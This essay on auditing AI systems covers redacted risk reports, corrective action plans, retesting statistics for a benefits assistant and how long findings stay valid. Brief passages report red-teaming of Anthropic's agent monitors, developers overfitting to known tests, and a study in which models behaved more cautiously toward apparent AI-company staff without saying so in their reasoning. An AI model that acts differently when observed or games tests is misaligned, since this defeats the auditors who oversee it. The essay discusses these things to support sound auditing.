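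McCandlish's argument is credible, and it has a safety reason behind it as well as a commercial one, since faster competitors would add to the acceleration that worries people. But it applies to nearly any good evidence on this subject, because the more convincingly a document shows how AI speeds up research, the more useful it is to a competitor. The public will therefore tend to see the weakest evidence. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. A second opinion would therefore be especially valuable. Anthropic could show the full evidence to another evaluator or a government body, or publish it after a year or two, when competitors have probably learned the same things. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress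 to demand the full version.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR doesn't use the accountants' terms, but this resembles a qualified conclusion, in which auditors accept the main claim and state an exception.

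METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report, which gave a different impression from the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was not false and had no words blacked out, so checking only the marked redactions would not have revealed the problem. Auditors who vouch for a public version should also compare what an ordinary reader would conclude from each version.

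### Publishing the report on the benefits assistant

The agency's legislators and managers get the full report, and residents get a public version. The auditors should publish it in Spanish as well as English, because the people with most reason to read it may not read English well. The Spanish result belongs in the first sentence of the summary and of any press release, since few people will open the appendix. At the front, the auditors could add:

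> The auditors compared this public version with the full report. The agency removed only names and claim numbers, from 37 of the questions in the appendix, and no finding depends on them. In the auditors' opinion, readers of this version would reach the same conclusion as readers of the full report. The agency reviewed a draft for factual accuracy but had no right to approve the report. An appendix lists its comments and the auditors' decisions on them.

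## Corrective action, retesting and expiry of findings

Publishing Finding 2 doesn't correct the benefits assistant's Spanish answers. The auditors should also get the agency to commit to specific steps, and the report should state what evidence would close the finding.

The US government requires similar commitments from outside organisations that spend its grants. Under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online version of federal regulations, the auditee must respond to every finding with a corrective action plan, in a document separate from the auditor's findings. The plan gives a contact person, the action and the expected completion date. An auditee that disagrees with a finding must explain why in detail. The plan doesn't have to cover containment, which limits the harm until the repair is ready, or say what would prove that the repair worked. An AI audit needs both:

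| Step | Owner | Deadline | Evidence for closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: warn users in Spanish that an answer may be wrong, and tell them how to reach Spanish-speaking staff | Head of digital services | 9 November 2026 | The auditors see the warning on the public website |
| Correction: save a copy of the outdated Spanish index, then replace it | Head of digital services | 16 November 2026 | A retest shows an error rate below 5% |
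| Corrective action: find out why the index went out of date, and change the procedure | Head of digital services | 1 January 2027, when benefit rules next change | The index contains the new rules on the day they take effect |
| Remedy: search the logs for eligible people whom the assistant told not to apply, and contact those the agency can identify | Head of claims | 31 January 2027 | The auditors check a sample of the cases |

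The agency could easily forget the last row, because the finding is about an error rate. But a new index doesn't help people who already lost a benefit in September.

### Claimed and verified fixes

On 16 November the agency tells the auditors that it has replaced the index. Until they have checked, the report should present this as the agency's claim. These labels would keep claims and checks apart:

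| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, disputed | The auditee has not agreed to do enough |
| Open, action agreed | The auditee has agreed to act but has not finished |
| Auditee reports fixed, not verified | The auditors have not tested the claim |
| Verified fixed | The auditors have tested it; the entry gives the date, version and method |
| Closed, not fixed | Nobody plans further action; the entry gives the reason |

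Official labels can mislead readers about whether a problem has been fixed. Ukraine Oversight's *Recommendations Tracker*, a US government site, uses "open and resolved" for a recommendation that an agency has accepted but not yet carried out, which many readers would take to mean that the problem is gone. "Closed" can also include recommendations that were never implemented. In 2009 GAO reported on 3,099 recommendations it had made to the Defense Department over eight years. It had closed 61% as implemented and 12% as not implemented, either because the department refused to act or because circumstances had changed. A statement that 73% were closed would have been true but would have greatly overstated the department's progress. In GAO's current list, *Government Operations*, recommendations stay open until GAO has confirmed what the agency did.

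Certifiers sometimes close a finding on less evidence. Brand Compliance, a certification firm, may wait until the next audit to check whether the client's action on a minor nonconformity worked. In the Dutch case described earlier, according to European Accreditation, the certifier closed the nonconformity after seeing a revised meeting template and waited until the first surveillance audit to check whether the template was being used. In an AI audit report, the right label for such a finding would be "action agreed".

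To discourage false claims, the federal grant rules require the auditee to list the status of earlier findings and the auditor to check the list. If the list materially misrepresents a finding's status, the auditor reports this as a new finding. Auditors must also mark findings that repeat one from the previous audit. However, the auditee may drop an uncorrected finding from the list after two years if the government agency isn't following it up and never issued a decision on it. An AI audit shouldn't copy this rule, because an uncorrected fault can still cause harm when no agency is following it up.

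### Retesting the benefits assistant

The auditors first put the same 400 Spanish questions to the public website, then 1,200 fresh ones drawn at random from past enquiries:

| Spanish test | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval | Against the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October, old index | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 6.6–12.2% | Above it |
| New index, same questions | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 2.1–5.8% | Inconclusive |
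| New index, fresh questions | 1,200 | 42 | 3.5% | 2.6–4.7% | Within it |

Both retests gave the same error rate, but only the larger one shows that the rate is below 5%. The auditors could have predicted this. If the true rate is 3.5%, a test of 400 questions has about a 25% chance of putting the whole interval below 5%. With 1,200 questions the chance is about 70%, and a 90% chance requires about 2,000 questions.

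A larger sample would still have needed new questions, because the auditors had used the original 400 to find the fault. They had also published those questions, so an agency could add the 400 correct answers to the assistant's documents and get a perfect score without improving its answers to other questions.

Developers of frontier models can overfit to known tests in the same way. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditors' consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test. Old questions are still useful for checking that repaired answers stay correct and that the repair hasn't made other answers wrong.

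The report should list every retest, including the failures. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 5% has about a 2.5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the agency could order ten independent tests and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be about 22%.

English also needs a retest, because the new Spanish index might change how the shared search software ranks documents or bring Spanish passages into English answers. The October result was close to inconclusive, so even slight damage would matter. If the English error rate is still 3%, a retest with 600 new questions would be inconclusive about a third of the time, and one with 1,200 about one time in twenty. Until the auditors retest English, the favourable finding applies only to the assistant as it was before the repair.

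The corrective action will take longer to verify. A2LA, an accreditation body, suggests that laboratories may want to wait one or two months after a corrective action before reviewing it, so that they have enough data. The auditors could test the new index at once because they supplied the questions, but they can't test the updating procedure until a benefit rule changes. The entry for Finding 2 could therefore read:

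> As of 4 December 2026, the auditors have verified that the Spanish error rate is within the limit. After the agency replaced the index, the assistant answered 42 of 1,200 fresh questions wrongly (3.5%; 95% interval 2.6–4.7%). An earlier retest on the original 400 questions was inconclusive (14 wrong, or 3.5%; 95% interval 2.1–5.8%). The procedure for updating the index remains open until the auditors check it after the rule change on 1 January 2027. The agency's search for people affected by the old answers also remains open. The auditors have not yet retested English.

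At an error rate of 3.5%, the assistant still gives about 1,750 wrong answers a month in Spanish. The auditors should count how many of the 42 errors were answers telling eligible people not to apply, because the worst errors may have fallen less than the total.

### Why findings go out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The most obvious reason is a new model, but a supplier may also change the existing one without the agency noticing.

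Giving a model new tools can make a finding out of date even if the model stays the same. OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations tested models as chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. If the agency let the assistant file claims, a test of its answers would reveal little about whether it files the right claims.

A system can also reach people the auditors didn't have in mind. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that evaluators implicitly test for a typical adult and so miss harms to children, adolescents and older people. They list five factors that affect how a system's behaviour leads to injury, such as how well users understand its limits and how much is at stake in their decisions. Four of these are elevated in people over 65, more than at any other stage of life. The scheme is a proposal based on reported incidents and psychological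 research, so auditors can't use it to calculate risk, but it gives them good reason to re-examine the system if, for example, the agency starts directing pensioners to the assistant.

Finally, a finding can expire even when the system does not change. The Spanish errors arose because the index had not been updated to reflect changes in benefit rules. This makes it hard to define a valid version of the assistant, since its documents must be updated for its answers to stay correct.

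### Validity conditions, triggers and monitoring

A validity condition states what has to stay true for a finding to hold. The auditors could write:

> These findings apply to release 4.1 with its present model, instructions, search software and functions. They expire on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the agency changes any of these or offers the assistant to a new group of users. Routine updates to the benefit documents do not cause the findings to expire unless the weekly check of answers raises an alarm.

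Such conditions take almost no effort to write, but they work only if someone notices when they are no longer met. The agency's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes to the model, and the expiry date protects readers if a change goes unreported.

When a condition fails, the auditors have to decide how much to repeat. *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment*, by AI Assurance Lab, a group that assesses AI tools for medical learners, distinguishes a limited reassessment from a full one. The possible triggers it lists include a new model, material changes to instructions, different retrieval sources, altered safety controls, and a new use or group of learners. For the benefits assistant, a new index calls for retests in both languages, while a new model would justify repeating the whole audit.

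If the triggers are too sensitive, the agency will pay for constant retests and may postpone useful updates to keep a favourable finding. If they are too loose, a series of small changes can produce a very different system that nobody has audited. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new certification. They suggest deep reviews of things that change slowly, like governance, once or twice a year, reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also propose "live certification", in which a certificate automatically loses its standing after a material change until someone reviews it.

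Monitoring can catch changes that no trigger covers. Suppose the agency grades 100 random Spanish answers every week and raises an alarm at eight or more errors. With a true error rate of 3.5%, it would get a false alarm about once in 41 weeks. If the rate returned to 9%, the chance of an alarm would be 69% in the first week and 90% within two weeks. But if the rate rose only to 5.5%, just over the limit, the alarm would take more than five weeks on average. The agency would also have to grade 5,200 answers a year, more than in four retests of 1,200 answers each, and staff would have to read residents' conversations.

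Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they used.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators work continuously inside frontier developers, partly to test whether corrective measures stay effective. The evaluators would publish a report at least quarterly that lists any recommendations the company hasn't addressed. The company would make a senior employee accountable for its response and publish its own plan and progress reports. The paper acknowledges that this takes staff time on both sides and may slow other work. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison could reduce this burden.

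### Do AI companies act on findings?

The EU requires large online platforms to publish what they will do about an unfavourable audit. AI developers often have no such duty when outsiders find a problem with a model. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Casper, Singh and colleagues, searched for public signs that companies respond anyway.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response,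 such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have dealt with some, and in principle all, of the 154 findings (86%) that have no documented response. A company may have repaired a fault quietly, announced a new safeguard without mentioning who prompted it, or withheld details that would help attackers. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. A documented response doesn't prove that the repair worked, so some of the 25 other findings may still be unresolved. The study provides good evidence that the public usually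 can't tell whether a finding has been resolved, which is a serious problem when the risks are significant.

Federal agencies' record on GAO recommendations looks much better. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site, GAO reported in January 2026 that agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations it made five years earlier. The comparison isn't a fair measure of diligence, because the agencies had five years and GAO was counting recommendations rather than findings. GAO could calculate its figure because it follows up each recommendation. The Belfer researchers call for formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up. If AI companies published a status for every significant finding, using labels like those above, a later study could count the repairs themselves rather than announcements.

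### Can auditors keep pace?

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's science and independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that evaluations take a lot of time and money and depend on data, logs and model access that companies hold. A company could therefore accept a first audit and refuse the retest. The contract should settle access for retests before anyone knows the findings.

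Recent inspections inside companies have been small. Charnock and colleagues describe one from March 2026 in which a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

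Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that auditors are also short of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. He also thinks auditors who work beside a company's staff will find it harder to criticise them. Continuous assessment adds to this difficulty because the auditors stay longer. Having a different team do the retests would partly address it.

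Newer models may also make old methods less reliable. Krywko describes an August study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, so a retest should combine prepared questions with ordinary conversations.

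Auditors probably can't repeat a full audit for every new model. They can make their results last longer by also examining how a company tests changes, handles complaints and decides on releases, since these procedures usually change more slowly than the models. For example, a finding that the benefits agency never retests Spanish after an update would still matter after release 4.1 was replaced.
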